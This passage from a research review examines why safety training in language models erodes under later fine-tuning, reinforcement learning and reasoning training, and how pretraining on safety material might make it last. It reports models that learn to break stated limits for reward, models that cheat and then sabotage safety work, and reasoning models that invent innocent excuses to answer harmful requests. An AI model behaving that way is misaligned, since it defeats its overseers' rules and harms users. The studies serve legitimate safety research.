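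The experiments in the paper test other parts of the theory. Springer and colleagues calculated gradients on 100 safe responses and found that a few directions do account for most of the curvature, as the first condition requires. They then fine-tuned Qwen3 1.7B and Llama 3.2 3B on seven datasets and calculated an overlap score, which measures how far the change in the weights lies along the sensitive directions. A judging model rated the answers to 520 harmful requests from 1 (harmless) to 5. These are the ratings for Llama, which scored 1.11 before any fine-tuning:

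| Fine-tuning data | Full fine-tuning | LoRA |
|---|---|---|
| Dialogue summaries | 1.77 | 1.10 |
| 100 random Alpaca examples | 1.76 | 1.31 |
| 100 school mathematics problems | 1.38 | 1.10 |
| 100 Alpaca examples chosen to break safety | 3.70 | 1.18 |
| Risky financial advice | 3.82 | 4.71 |
| Bad medical advice | 3.65 | 2.46 |
| Openly harmful answers | 4.51 | 4.89 |

With full fine-tuning, the overlap score separated the bad advice and the harmful answers from the three ordinary datasets. It did not clearly distinguish the chosen Alpaca examples, the one set of harmless-looking answers that severely damaged Llama. With LoRA, the score was not clearly related to harmfulness. Computing the score also requires the changed weights, so a developer can use it in place of a safety test but still has to fine-tune the model first.

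Springer and colleagues did not measure the third condition, which would take too much computing power, or track how the damage grew over time. The fourth-power law is therefore untested in language models.

Two other results make the second condition doubtful. Peng and colleagues found that new tasks disturbed the sensitive directions in their networks far more than random updates would, and their own theory predicts this from the first step. Wang and colleagues found that movement towards danger was fastest at the start and then slowed, whereas movement along a path that bends towards danger from a safe start should speed up. But their danger direction may not match the directions of steepest curvature, so Wang and colleagues' result is only indirect evidence against the theory.

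### Compliance overtakes refusal

According to the routing account, a fine-tuned model can still recognise a harmful request but fail to refuse it. Zhang and colleagues found that harmful and harmless requests remained clearly separable in Llama 3 8B's activations after harmless fine-tuning, but that its activations on harmful requests moved towards those associated with compliance. Guo and colleagues argue that the change happens mainly in the last layers, where the model converts what it has recognised into a refusal or an answer.

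Their first evidence concerns Fisher sharpness, a measure of how strongly the most sensitive direction in a group of weights affects a behaviour. For each of 100 harmful requests, they calculated the gradient g of the log-probability of a written refusal. The sharpness is

A = the largest value, over all directions v of length 1, of the average of (g · v)²

Suppose a group has two weights, and two requests give gradients of (3, 0) and (1, 0). The sharpness is then (9 + 1)/2 = 5, all of it along the first weight. Changing the second weight slightly would not affect the refusals.

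Refusal depended on fewer directions than answering science questions did. The strongest direction held 49 per cent of the curvature in the top 64 directions for refusals, and 27 per cent for science questions. Extra safety training reduced the sharpness for refusals about a hundredfold in most layers. After fine-tuning on 100 Alpaca examples, the middle layers became flatter still, but the sharpness of the last layer's MLP output weights rose 11.2-fold. In a comparison model trained on the science questions, the sharpness of the same weights rose only 1.2-fold.

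Guo and colleagues see this sharpening as the cause of the fragility, but it could also be a consequence of the lost refusals. The gradient of a refusal's log-probability shrinks as the refusal becomes more likely. For a single choice between refusing and complying, the slope of the log-probability with respect to the logit is 1 − p, where p is the probability of refusing. Raising p from 0.9 to 0.99 reduces the squared slope a hundredfold, from 0.01 to 0.0001, and lowering p again reverses the change. Safety training would therefore reduce the measured sharpness, and losing refusals would increase it, even if nothing else about the model's structure had changed. This effect does not explain why the middle layers kept flattening while the last ones sharpened, so the location of the change is more informative than its size.

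The second test used a logit lens, which applies the model's final output step to the activations of an earlier layer to show which tokens those activations make more likely. In the safety-trained Llama model, the logits for refusal tokens rose above those for compliance tokens in the late layers. After the harmless fine-tuning, the refusal logits still rose through the middle and late layers, but the compliance logits rose earlier and reached higher values. This is the best evidence that the refusal signal survives fine-tuning but is outcompeted by the compliance signal.

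Guo and colleagues then used activation patching to move activations between the two models. They ran both on the same harmful request, replaced one layer's activations in the fine-tuned model with those from the safety-trained one, and measured how much of the gap between refusal and compliance logits this restored. Replacing the last layer's activations at the position where the response begins restored 96.9 per cent of the gap. The reverse replacement made the safety-trained model favour compliance.

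The 96.9 per cent figure is weak evidence of where the damage occurred. A model calculates its next-token logits directly from the last layer's activations at the current position, so copying those activations across must transfer nearly all of the behaviour, wherever the damage is. The results for earlier layers are more informative. Replacing their activations had a smaller effect, which suggests that the later layers of the fine-tuned model push the response back towards compliance. This is not conclusive, because those later layers could still use unpatched activations from the rest of the prompt.

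Training on ten safety examples returned the attack success rate to 0 after fine-tuning on 100 Alpaca examples, and 50 safety examples were enough after fine-tuning on 5,000. Together with the effect of the added apology, this suggests that fine-tuning suppressed the models' refusals rather than erasing them. However, Guo and colleagues did not measure how often the retrained models refused harmless requests, which matters because other models have learned to refuse almost everything after brief training on refusals alone. They also did not use the same ten examples to train a model that had never learned to refuse, which would show how much of the recovery came from the earlier safety training.

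### Sharp or flat, early or late

The curvature and routing accounts appear to contradict each other about safety-trained models, partly because they measure different things. Springer and colleagues describe these models as sharply curved because a few directions have much higher curvature than the rest. Guo and colleagues describe them as flat because their overall curvature is low compared with the model before extra safety training. Both descriptions can hold, since a model's curvature can be low everywhere and still lie mostly in a few directions.

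Disagreement remains over what the level of curvature predicts. In the formula for safety loss, reducing the curvature h a hundredfold also reduces the damage from the same drift a hundredfold. Yet the flattened models of Guo and colleagues lost their refusals about as readily as the others. After 25 large updates, a model may be too far from its starting point for the curvature measured there to predict the damage well.

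The accounts also differ over where in the network the change occurs. Guo and colleagues point to the last layer. *RefusalGuard* reports the worst damage in the middle-to-late layers, and Zhang and colleagues found the clearest compliance signal around layer 14 of 32 in two Llama models. These findings are compatible if a shift towards compliance begins in the middle of the network and determines the output only near the end.

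Chopra (2026), in *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning*, seems to disagree with all of them, concluding that safety training changes the early layers most. Chopra fine-tuned Gemma 3 1B on 2,000 refusals and counted the features that switched on or off, using a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks activations down into simpler features. This training changed 30 features in layer 7 and 10 in layer 22, while three other tasks changed at least as many features in layer 22 as in layer 7.

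The method selects unusual directions of change and lists ten features for each, so the counts of 30 and 10 mean only that there were three such directions in the early layer and one in the late layer. When Chopra directly compared features before and after training, however, the late layer had changed more. Similarity fell to 0.898 in layer 7 and to 0.707 in layer 22. The experiment also concerns adding refusals to a model, which need not involve the same layers as losing them.

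### An experiment to separate the accounts

The four accounts make different predictions about a single fine-tuning run on harmless data. Researchers could use small steps, save many copies of the model, and measure how far its responses to harmful requests move from the original ones, using KL divergence as the safety loss. They would also need a few variations of the run:

| Account | Result that would support it |
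|---|---|
| Gradient conflict | The loss grows about fourfold when training time doubles, and leaving out the riskiest examples largely prevents it |
| Shallow alignment | Refusals survive if the fine-tuning loss ignores the first few tokens of each answer |
| Curvature | The first updates miss the sensitive directions, and the loss then grows about 16-fold when training time doubles |
| Routing | The original weights of the last layers restore refusals in the fine-tuned model, and the fine-tuned weights remove them from the original |

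Exchanging weights would be a stronger test of routing than exchanging activations, because it would show which layers had changed their function. Researchers used the same approach to locate the change of strategy in the small network that stopped learning from its prompts. All the variations would have to change the weights by a similar total amount, since a model whose weights change less usually keeps more of its refusals whatever the cause. More than one prediction could be correct. For instance, risky examples might make direct openings more likely through changes in the last layers.

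### Protection over longer training

Guo and colleagues tested two ways of limiting the damage, LoRA and adaptive sharpness-aware minimisation (ASAM). ASAM calculates each update at a nearby point where the loss is higher, which steers training towards flatter regions. The table gives the attack success rates after fine-tuning on 100 and 5,000 Alpaca examples.

| Model | LoRA, 100 | LoRA, 5,000 | ASAM, 100 | ASAM, 5,000 |
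|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 2.4% | 44.8% | 63.3% | 68.5% |
| Llama, 256 safety examples | 24.5% | 58.8% | 77.6% | 67.3% |
| Llama, 10,000 safety examples | 11.0% | 31.2% | 42.1% | 49.4% |
| Qwen | 4.5% | 9.1% | 32.7% | 60.3% |
| Qwen, 256 safety examples | 0.1% | 21.2% | 18.7% | 52.1% |
| Qwen, 10,000 safety examples | 2.5% | 16.7% | 24.5% | 34.2% |

LoRA gave much better protection than ASAM, but the attack success rate under LoRA still rose with more data in all six models. LoRA also preserved general knowledge. After 5,000 examples, the ordinary Llama model scored 65.3 per cent on MMLU with LoRA and 28.0 per cent with full fine-tuning. LoRA may therefore protect refusals by changing the model less overall, rather than by shielding a particular safety mechanism. Extra safety training on 10,000 examples had done little against full fine-tuning, but under LoRA it reduced the Llama model's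 final attack success rate from 44.8 to 31.2 per cent.

LoRA does not stop safety from declining on larger datasets either. Wang and colleagues used it to train Qwen3-8B on between 3,000 and 50,000 Alpaca examples. The final safety score, from a reward model, was 3.8 with the smallest dataset and −0.3 with the largest, which also moved the weights further along the danger direction.

How much filtering the data helps depends on the model and the dataset. Zhang and colleagues removed the riskiest fifth of 10,000 examples before fine-tuning with LoRA. This lowered the attack success rate from 61.8 to 32.5 per cent for Llama 3.1 on Alpaca, still about three times the original 11.0, and only from 79.0 to 60.0 per cent for Llama 3 on Dolly. Many low-risk examples can evidently do as much harm together as a few dangerous ones, so a developer who filters the data may still need replay or another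 round of safety training.

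## Safety training followed by capability training

The capability training that follows safety training in a commercial model uses far more data than a hundred harmless examples. Much of it is preference training or reinforcement learning (RL), whereas supervised fine-tuning (SFT) caused most of the losses of safe behaviour described so far. Some models have kept most of their safe behaviour after such capability training, and others have lost most of it.

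### The order of training

If only ordinary forgetting were involved, performance on the first task should decline, whether that task concerned safety or capability. Two studies trained models in both orders, and their results differ on which kind of training lasts.

Ung, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Chained Tuning Leads to Biased Forgetting*, fine-tuned the base version of Llama 2 7B on one safety task and one capability task, with 2,261 examples of each. The capability tasks were questions about science (ARC) and common sense (CQA and CQA2). In the safety tasks, the model judged whether statements about demographic groups were toxic (ToxiGen), answered questions designed to expose social bias (BBQ), or replied to complaints about an unsafe remark. The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy the model lost on the first task after learning the second.

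| Pair of tasks | Capability first: loss on capability | Safety first: loss on safety |
|---|---|---|
| ARC and ToxiGen | 0.1 | 6.9 |
| ARC and BBQ | 1.0 | 43.5 |
| CQA and ToxiGen | −0.1 | 4.0 |
| CQA and BBQ | 16.9 | 46.9 |
| CQA2 and ToxiGen | 9.3 | 38.1 |
| CQA2 and BBQ | 7.4 | 13.5 |

The replies to complaints lost less, between 0.8 and 4.4 points, but the safety task lost more than the capability task did in all nine pairs.

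Part of this gap arises because accuracy on CQA2 had less room to fall. It was only 61 per cent before the second task, and guessing on its yes/no questions scores 50, so it had about 11 points to lose. Training on ToxiGen removed 9.3 of them, or 84 per cent. In the opposite order, ToxiGen lost 38.1 of the 41 points it had above guessing, or 92 per cent. Science questions also draw on knowledge from pretraining, which may have made the ability to answer them harder to remove.

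Ung and colleagues suggest that models forget safety tasks more because training on them ends where the loss has higher curvature. The curvature was higher for ToxiGen and BBQ but not for the replies to complaints, which the model forgot least. This pattern fits the curvature account of Springer and colleagues, though it comes from only six tasks.

The losses were also uneven. In all three sequences that began with ToxiGen, accuracy fell furthest on statements about Muslims, in one case by 10 points more than the average. An overall safety score would not show this. Brief retraining on a small part of the forgotten task helped the model recover.

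Benjamin Plaut found the opposite asymmetry in agents, which are models that use software tools to carry out tasks. In *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents*, four open models with 7 to 14 billion parameters worked on ToolEmu, a set of 144 tasks with simulated tools. Most of the requests are legitimate but leave room for a dangerous mistake. In one, a user wants to increase a patient's dose of a diabetes drug but doesn't give the amount. A model that guesses the amount instead of asking scores badly on safety. A judging model rated safety and helpfulness separately, each from 0 to 3.

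All four models had already received safety training from their developers, yet they usually acted at the first opportunity instead of checking. Plaut therefore trained them himself, first for safety and then for helpfulness, using direct preference optimisation (DPO) with LoRA both times. Persistence is the share of the safety gap between the safety-only and helpfulness-only models that remains after both stages. For example, if the safety-only model scored 2.5 and the helpfulness-only model 1.5, a score of 2.34 after both stages would give a persistence of 0.84.

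He found that average at both penalty strengths he tried, with individual models ranging from 0.64 to 1.05. When helpfulness training came first, its persistence averaged only 0.11 and 0.04, so the later safety training removed nearly all of the gain in helpfulness.

Plaut has not ruled out that his helpfulness training was weak. The original models already tended to act at once, so the training may have added little. He hypothesises that safe and helpful behaviour overlap in these tasks, so that a safety-trained agent would also be close to a good solution for helpfulness. This fits poorly with another of his results. Across all the training sequences, models that gained safety lost helpfulness in proportion, with a straight line accounting for 77 per cent of the variation (R² = 0.77).

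The result may also hold only for careful conduct on legitimate tasks. Plaut cites three studies from 2025 in which further training made agents more willing to carry out harmful requests.

### Mathematics and code

The best evidence that refusals can survive capability training comes from RL with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks the model's answers to mathematics or coding problems. *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff* (Cho, Song and colleagues, 2025) compared Qwen2.5 models before and after such training on 1,418 harmful prompts from five datasets. The share of harmful answers fell by an average of 3.2 percentage points after RL, but rose by an average of 24.8 points in two models that had learned to reason through SFT instead.

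The average for RL includes models that were unsafe to begin with. Qwen2.5-Math-7B gave harmful answers to 62.6 per cent of the prompts in the largest dataset, BeaverTails, and one RL run reduced this to 38.0. The models that developers had already tuned as assistants are a better test of whether safety training lasts. These are their rates on the same dataset:

| Starting model | Before | RL on mathematics | RL on code | SFT on reasoning |
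|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 14.3% | 17.1% | 14.9% | not tested |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 9.9% | 15.7% | not tested | 27.5% and 50.3% |

The larger model's rise of 5.8 points after RL is about four times its standard error, so RL probably weakened the model's safety a little. The model's rates hardly changed on the four smaller datasets. SFT weakened safety far more, but the SFT models had also learned from different data, so the comparison does not show how much of the difference came from the training method.

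Cho and colleagues also offer a theory. For each prompt, they suppose that the model chooses among several paths r to an answer. The best policy under RL with a KL penalty of strength β is

p*(r) ∝ p₀(r) · w(r), with w(r) = exp(g(r)/β)

where p₀ is the original model's probability for a path and g is the path's chance of earning the reward. If s(r) is the chance that a path is safe, the overall safety rate changes by

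Cov(s, w) / E[w]

When success and safety are statistically independent, the covariance is zero and safety stays the same. The simplest case is a harmful request on which the model cannot earn any reward. Every path then has g = 0 and w = 1, so the model should answer exactly as it did before.

This argument omits the mechanism by which capability training is thought to weaken safety training. The objective averages over the training prompts, which are mathematics problems, so neither the reward nor the penalty applies to harmful requests. Responses to those requests change because they depend on the same weights, an effect the theorem does not cover.

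For cases without independence, Cho and colleagues prove a limit on the change in safety, but it is too loose to be useful. For a prompt that the original model answers correctly half the time, with the very small β used for the 7-billion-parameter models (0.0001), the limit is 1, which allows the safety rate to change by 100 percentage points.

Yong and Bach (2026), in *Self-Jailbreaking*, report a much worse outcome. They tested nine models of 0.6 to 32 billion parameters that had learned to write out their reasoning by training on harmless mathematics, science or code. After that training, the attack success rate on 313 harmful requests rose from below 5 per cent to between 60 and 95 per cent.

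The reasoning models could still recognise harm, judging 95 to 99 per cent of the same requests unsafe when asked to classify them. But in their written reasoning they often supplied an innocent purpose that the user had not mentioned, or treated the request as hypothetical, and then answered it. This kind of reasoning appeared in 20 to 60 per cent of the successful attacks, so it does not explain the rest. Its typical phrases did not occur in the 1,000 examples used to train s1.1, one of the model families tested.

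The 32-billion-parameter s1.1 model kept most of its knowledge about safety in tests by Harmon and colleagues, but it gave harmful answers to half of the BeaverTails prompts in tests by Cho and colleagues.

Yong and Bach tested the effect of the excuses in 102 cases. They had the model rewrite each sentence containing an excuse until the excuse was gone, then compared how the two versions changed the activations. The excuses raised a measure of compliance by 3.1 and lowered a measure of perceived harm by 2.9, while the rewritten sentences had no clear effect on either. When they strengthened the perceived-harm direction after an excuse, the model again refused in many cases.

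The excuses are unlikely to be the whole cause, however. In s1.1-7B, the activations already leaned towards compliance at the end of the user's request, before the model had written any reasoning. Training on harmless data seems to have made the model more likely to comply, and the excuses then increased that likelihood further.

Yong and Bach prevented the loss by retraining s1.1-7B from its starting model with as few as 50 examples of reasoning about safety mixed into the 1,000 examples of science and mathematics. The retrained model refused more than 95 per cent of the test requests and reasoned as well as before. About 37 per cent of its safe responses still contained an excuse, but the model refused anyway. Because the safety examples were present throughout training, the experiment does not show how easily they would reverse the loss after it had occurred.

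The two studies' findings agree on SFT with reasoning examples but conflict on RL. Two of the models that failed in Yong and Bach's tests had learned to reason through RL alone. The studies used different starting models, prompts and scoring. Yong and Bach set their threshold at 2 on a harmfulness scale from 1 to 5, while the judge that produced Cho and colleagues' percentages counts only unambiguous harm. Testing both sets of models with the same prompts and scoring would show how much of the disagreement comes from the way the models were tested.

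### Distance from the original model

The leading explanation for RL's milder effects is that it is on-policy, meaning the model trains on outputs it has just produced. SFT usually trains the model on answers from people or other models, which may be very different from anything it would have written.

Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, argue that forgetting depends on how far training moves a model's outputs on the new task. They measure the distance by KL divergence,

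KL = Σ p₀(y) · ln(p₀(y) / p(y))

where p₀ and p are the probabilities that the original and the fine-tuned model give to an output y. The sum runs over all possible outputs, and the result is averaged over prompts from the new task.

One of their experiments shows why two equally accurate models can lie at different distances. A small network sees a handwritten digit and has to name any digit that is even or odd to match. Suppose that, for a certain even digit, it says "4" with probability 0.8 and "8" with probability 0.2. Both answers are right, so RL has no reason to change anything and the distance stays at 0. If the supplied labels for SFT are "8" nine times out of ten, the network moves to 0.1 and 0.9, and the distance is

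0.8 · ln(0.8/0.1) + 0.2 · ln(0.2/0.9) = 1.66 − 0.30 = 1.36

Labels that moved it only to 0.6 and 0.4 would give a distance of 0.09. Accuracy is perfect in every case.

Shenfeld and colleagues tested forgetting on pictures of clothing, which the network had also learned to classify. The KL distance on the digits accounted for 96 per cent of the variation in forgetting, whether the network had trained by RL or SFT. Measures of how far the weights or activations had moved accounted for 34 to 58 per cent. The researchers then worked out which correct labels would keep the KL distance smallest. SFT on those labels caused less forgetting than RL, so RL's advantage seems to come from the outputs the network learns rather than from the algorithm itself.

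They also trained Qwen2.5 3B on mathematics, science questions and tool use, and trained a robot model to pick up a can. RL left older skills nearly unchanged, even without a penalty on KL divergence. SFT reached similar scores on the new tasks but weakened the older skills. In the language models, the distance explained 71 per cent of the variation in forgetting. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* recommends the distance as a practical way to estimate forgetting and quotes the 96 per cent figure from the digit experiment.

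A second difference between RL and SFT is that RL also pushes the model away from its wrong answers. To separate the effects of the two differences, Shenfeld and colleagues compared four methods on the science questions. The two on-policy methods caused less forgetting and kept the model closer to the original than the two that used fixed outputs, even though only one method in each pair penalised wrong answers.

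To explain why RL stays close to the original model, Shenfeld and colleagues prove that, under simplifying conditions, RL with right-or-wrong rewards reaches the closest distribution that is always right. Here distance is measured in the opposite direction (p and p₀ exchanged). For example, suppose a model answers "4" with probability 0.4, "8" with 0.1 and a wrong digit with 0.5. The closest distribution that is always right discards the wrong answers and rescales the other two to 0.8 and 0.2. They do not explain why a large shift on one task should damage others.

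Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025) ran a similar comparison in *Retaining by Doing* and included two safety datasets among the older tasks. "Gain" is the improvement on the new task and "drop" is the average decline on the older tasks, both in percentage points.

| Model and new task | SFT gain | SFT drop | RL gain | RL drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, following instructions | 25.2 | 27.8 | 18.4 | 3.4 |
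| Llama 3.1 8B, general knowledge | 11.1 | 38.5 | 14.6 | −0.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, arithmetic | 25.5 | 36.4 | 60.4 | −0.5 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, following instructions | 24.2 | 5.6 | 17.0 | 0.2 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, general knowledge | 9.4 | 14.6 | 8.4 | 0.2 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, arithmetic | 10.4 | 29.2 | 29.2 | −0.3 |

Removing the KL penalty from RL made little difference in most settings. SFT on correct answers from the original model still caused severe forgetting, even though the model had written those answers itself. Generating new answers at the start of each pass through the data largely prevented the forgetting. The training outputs therefore need to come from a model close to the current one, but a developer does not have to generate new ones at every step.

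Chen and colleagues found that RL caused more forgetting than SFT in a simulation where the model's outputs formed a single cluster. This might be expected, because RL concentrates probability on a few successful answers while SFT spreads it over all the examples. But when the model had separate clusters for old knowledge and the new task, RL moved the new cluster and left the old one mostly unchanged, while SFT drew probability away from the old one. If refusals and mathematics occupy separate clusters in this sense, RL on mathematics should leave refusals in place.

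These results do not settle whether refusals follow the same pattern. The drops in the table are averages across safety and other skills, and Shenfeld and colleagues did not test refusals. Chen and colleagues report that distance did not always predict forgetting. Harmon and colleagues found no consistent difference between RL and SFT among the released models they compared, though those models had been trained on different data.

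Plaut's result is harder to explain this way, because safety persisted even though his training was not on-policy. His preference data came from a fixed collection of attempts by 27 models. LoRA and DPO's penalty on moving away from the starting model may have kept the trained model close to it. Measuring the distance between the two on harmful requests as well as on the new task would help, since a model could stay close on one and move far on the other.

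### When the reward favours breaking a rule

Staying close to the original model guards against accidental damage. It offers little protection when rule-breaking earns the highest reward, because RL then makes the model's own rule-breaking attempts more likely.

*Shortcuts and Boundaries* (Shen, 2026) introduces tasks with this conflict. An agent can complete each task within the stated rules, but some way of breaking them brings a higher reward than any permitted strategy. In one kind of task, the agent is allowed a limited number of calls to an outside service but can get more real work done by exceeding the limit. Shen trained Qwen3.5-4B by RL on the amount of work alone, and trained another copy with a penalty for any violation. The table shows results on the same set of tasks.

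| Measure | Before RL | Work reward only | With penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Profitable violations, limited allowance | 12.5% | 70.8% | 0% |
| Task completed within the rules, limited allowance | 72.9% | 25.0% | 91.7% |
| Work done with a larger allowance (maximum 1) | 0.83 | 1.00 | 0.97 |

Training on the work reward made the agent more capable, as its performance with the larger allowance shows. A developer who measured only the work would see steady progress and miss the growing number of violations. Some of these occurred on tasks where the original model had committed none in the recorded attempts.

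When a quarter of the training tasks contained a conflict, the rate of profitable violations reached 18.8 per cent, compared with 81.3 per cent after the same amount of training on conflicts alone. With further training on the mixture, the rate rose to 97.9 per cent after 128 updates. Over a long training run, a minority of badly designed tasks can therefore make profitable violations very common.

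In principle, the penalty works if it exceeds what the agent gains from a violation. If the best permitted strategy earns 0.7 and the best violation earns 1.0, any penalty above 0.3 makes compliance the better choice. Shen used a penalty of 1, which worked well when applied from the start of training but only partly removed violations that the agent had already learned. Good conduct also carried over to 32 new tasks in which the rules about evidence changed midway. The agent trained with the penalty finished these safely 89.1 per cent of the time, compared with 53.1 per cent for the agent trained on work alone.

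These experiments concern whether a small model obeys stated rules, not whether it refuses requests, and Shen did not give the model separate safety training first. They show how a mechanism that competes directly with safe behavior can form during capability training, and that this mechanism is harder to remove than to prevent.

A competing mechanism may also affect behavior beyond the tasks that produced it. Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) studied models that were first trained on text about ways to cheat a reward, then trained by RL on tasks that allowed cheating. According to a summary by OpenAI researchers, the models learned to cheat and, at about the same point in training, began trying to sabotage safety work.

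### Good conduct under later pressure

In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, the same researchers, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues, tested whether RL could also make good conduct generalise and persist. They replaced 5 per cent of an ordinary RL mixture with conversations in which the model was rewarded for 15 traits, such as honesty, openness to correction and caution about irreversible harm. The resulting model outscored one given the same amount of ordinary RL on 44 of 53 independent tests of alignment and benefit, and its average score across all 53 was 9.1 percentage points higher. Its scores in science, mathematics and coding were at least as high.

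The reward mattered more than the conversations, since no test improved significantly when the researchers kept the conversations but rewarded general helpfulness. The model trained for the traits refused in 2.7 per cent of everyday chats, compared with 1.5 per cent for the other model, but it still did better on questions that both models answered.

Jagadeesh and colleagues then tested how well this conduct held up, first by prompting the models to act as a bad medical adviser. The average score on health questions fell from 0.395 to 0.144 in the comparison model and from 0.455 to about 0.336 in the model trained for the traits. Both models responded about equally to a prompt that encouraged careful advice, so the training had not simply made the model ignore instructions.

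The second test, fine-tuning on bad medical advice, is closer to the question of lasting safety training. These are the resulting falls in score, on scales from 0 to 1:

| Test | Model before RL | Model after trait training |
|---|---|---|
| HealthBench (medical answers) | 0.35 | 0.31 |
| HealthBench Professional | 0.30 | 0.21 |
| General misalignment | 0.36 | 0.08 |
| Alignment questions | 0.46 | 0.07 |
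| Compliance with OpenAI's rules for its models | 0.27 | 0.16 |

The fine-tuning directly targeted medical answers, which deteriorated almost as much in the model with safety training as in the one without it. However, the harm spread much less to other subjects in the safety-trained model. That would be a valuable kind of durability, since emergent misalignment is dangerous mainly because it spreads.

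But the comparison model in this test had received no RL. The researchers acknowledge that a large amount of ordinary RL might entrench good conduct just as well, so the benefit may not come from the trait training. They also mixed the trait conversations into capability training instead of finishing them first, and neither test involved later capability training. The results show some resistance to harmful prompts and harmful data, but no one has yet tested whether the conduct would survive a long further stage of ordinary RL, including tasks that reward shortcuts.

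## Safety taught before post-training

Jagadeesh and colleagues added good conduct to the last stage of training. Other researchers add it much earlier, in pretraining or midtraining, before the model has learned to act as an assistant. They have two reasons to expect the effects to last. A model forms most of its mechanisms in pretraining, so safe behaviour learned then may share parts with skills that later training must preserve. And if fine-tuned models tend to return to their pretraining behaviour (elasticity), safer pretraining would make that behaviour safer. *Can Native Safety Travel?* (2026) calls the hoped-for result native safety, meaning safety that a model acquires in pretraining and keeps through later fine-tuning.

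There is also reason to expect safety taught early to be less durable. What a model learns first is followed by the most further training, and several of the abilities described so far faded during that kind of training.

### Safety material in pretraining

*Safety Pretraining* (2025) compares models that had safety material in their pretraining data with models that learned safety only from instruction tuning. After safety instruction tuning, all of them had low attack success rates. After further fine-tuning on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the rate rose only marginally in the models with safety pretraining but far more in the others. Safety pretraining also did not make models more likely to refuse harmless requests about sensitive topics.

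Fine-tuning on harmful data is a harder test. *Beyond Safe Data* (2026) describes a model that learned during pretraining to write short reflections on safety. Its attack success rate was near zero after harmless fine-tuning and stayed low after harmful fine-tuning. In SafeLM, the safety-pretrained model from the earlier work, harmful fine-tuning raised the rate above 75 per cent. But the researchers mixed about 30 examples from each model's earlier fine-tuning into the new data, and at test time they added a marker that prompts the model to start reflecting. Some of the durability may therefore come from reusing those examples and from the marker.

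### When to introduce the material

An experiment published in 2026 varied when safety training began during pretraining. The researchers pretrained models with 1.7 billion parameters on 600 billion tokens each. The models trained only on safe web text until, after 0, 20 or 60 per cent of the tokens, the researchers added harmful text rewritten in a safer form, examples of refusals and, in some versions, harmful text tagged as harmful. One model never got this material. The researchers then tuned every model on general instructions and then on one pass through GSM8K.

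The model without the safety material gave the most unsafe answers, even though it had trained only on safe text. The models that had started at 20 or 60 per cent were the safest before any fine-tuning, and after instruction tuning both still did better than the model without the material. The differences were clearest after the mathematics training, when the model that had started at 20 per cent had the lowest attack success rate, below that of the model that had started at 0.

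The ranking changed when the researchers generated answers with SafeBeam, which develops ten candidate answers in parallel and discards the half that the model rates as most likely to lead to the harmful tag. With SafeBeam, the model that had started at 0 per cent was the safest after the mathematics training.

The researchers suggest that a model may benefit from absorbing ordinary safe text before it learns about harm. Another possible explanation for the versions with tags is that models starting at 0 per cent trained on the most harmful text. Ordinary sampling does not use the tags, so this extra exposure could make harmful continuations more likely. SafeBeam would benefit from the same exposure, because the model has had longer to learn what the tag means.

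The start time also changes how much safety material a model gets, which the researchers acknowledge as a limitation. Starting at 0, 20 or 60 per cent of training leaves 600, 480 or 240 billion tokens of the new mixture. The 20 per cent model did better than the 0 per cent model with a fifth less of the mixture, so a larger amount cannot explain that result. But its lead over the 60 per cent model might come from getting twice as much of the mixture rather than getting it earlier. Separating the two effects would require giving every model the same amount and varying only when it gets it.

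Timing also had a different effect on resistance to jailbreaks. Against prompts with an automatically optimised suffix, it made no noticeable difference under ordinary sampling, but under SafeBeam, models first given safety material later in pretraining were more robust. The experiment supports including safety material in pretraining more strongly than it supports any particular starting point.

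### Text about well-behaved AI

Pretraining data can also affect how a model predicts an AI will behave. Web text contains a lot of fiction and commentary about AI systems that deceive people or seize power, and a model that learns to play an AI assistant may draw on this text. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, tested this by training models with 6.9 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens of web text, followed by 50 billion tokens of midtraining. For some models, about 1 per cent of the data consisted of synthetic documents in which an AI faces a high-stakes choice and acts well, or in which it acts badly.

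The misalignment test has 4,174 questions, each describing a situation and offering two actions. In one, the model is designing its successor and can make it loyal either to the developers' goals or to the model's own. The misalignment rate is the share of questions on which the model picks the misaligned action, averaged over eight versions of the prompt, four of which reverse the order of the options. Random guessing would give a rate of 50 per cent.

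All the models then went through the same post-training (supervised fine-tuning and DPO), adapted from the Olmo 3 recipe. The table gives misalignment rates on the 2,671 questions whose scenarios the synthetic documents covered. For the second column, the prompt described the model as a helpful, honest and harmless assistant.

| Synthetic documents | Base model | After post-training |
|---|---|---|
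| None | 45% | 34% |
| None, and most text about AI removed | 31% | 28% |
| Good AI, throughout | 9% | 9% |
| Good AI, midtraining only | 6% | 14% |
| Good AI, last 1 billion tokens only | 1% | 9% |
| Bad AI, throughout | 51% | 21% |
| Bad AI, midtraining only | 67% | 42% |
| Bad AI, last 1 billion tokens only | 74% | 43% |

The documents about good behaviour made a large difference that survived post-training. The difference also appeared on 1,503 textbook questions for which the researchers had written no documents, where the rates after post-training were 7 and 31 per cent.

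Adding 500 million tokens of these documents at the very end of base training worked as well, after post-training, as adding 5.5 billion throughout. The documents about bad behaviour raised the final rate of misalignment when they were added late, but the model trained on them throughout ended up less misaligned than the one with no synthetic documents. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make that behaviour easier for post-training to target. This would fit the timing experiment, in which the model without any harmful text was the least safe. However, each row of the table comes from a single pretraining run.

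Some of the difference between 34 and 9 per cent may reflect choosing by position rather than a preference for bad actions. The model without synthetic documents had the strongest tendency to choose an option by its position, and averaging over both orders gives such choices a score of 50 per cent. For example, a model that picks the first option regardless of content on 40 per cent of the questions, and the bad action on 10 per cent of the rest, has a misalignment rate of 0.4 × 50 + 0.6 × 10 = 26 per cent. Models can also score low without added documents. On the same questions, ordinary open models of similar size had rates of 8 per cent for Olmo 2, 13 for Olmo 3 and 19 for Llama 2.

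### Later fine-tuning of these models

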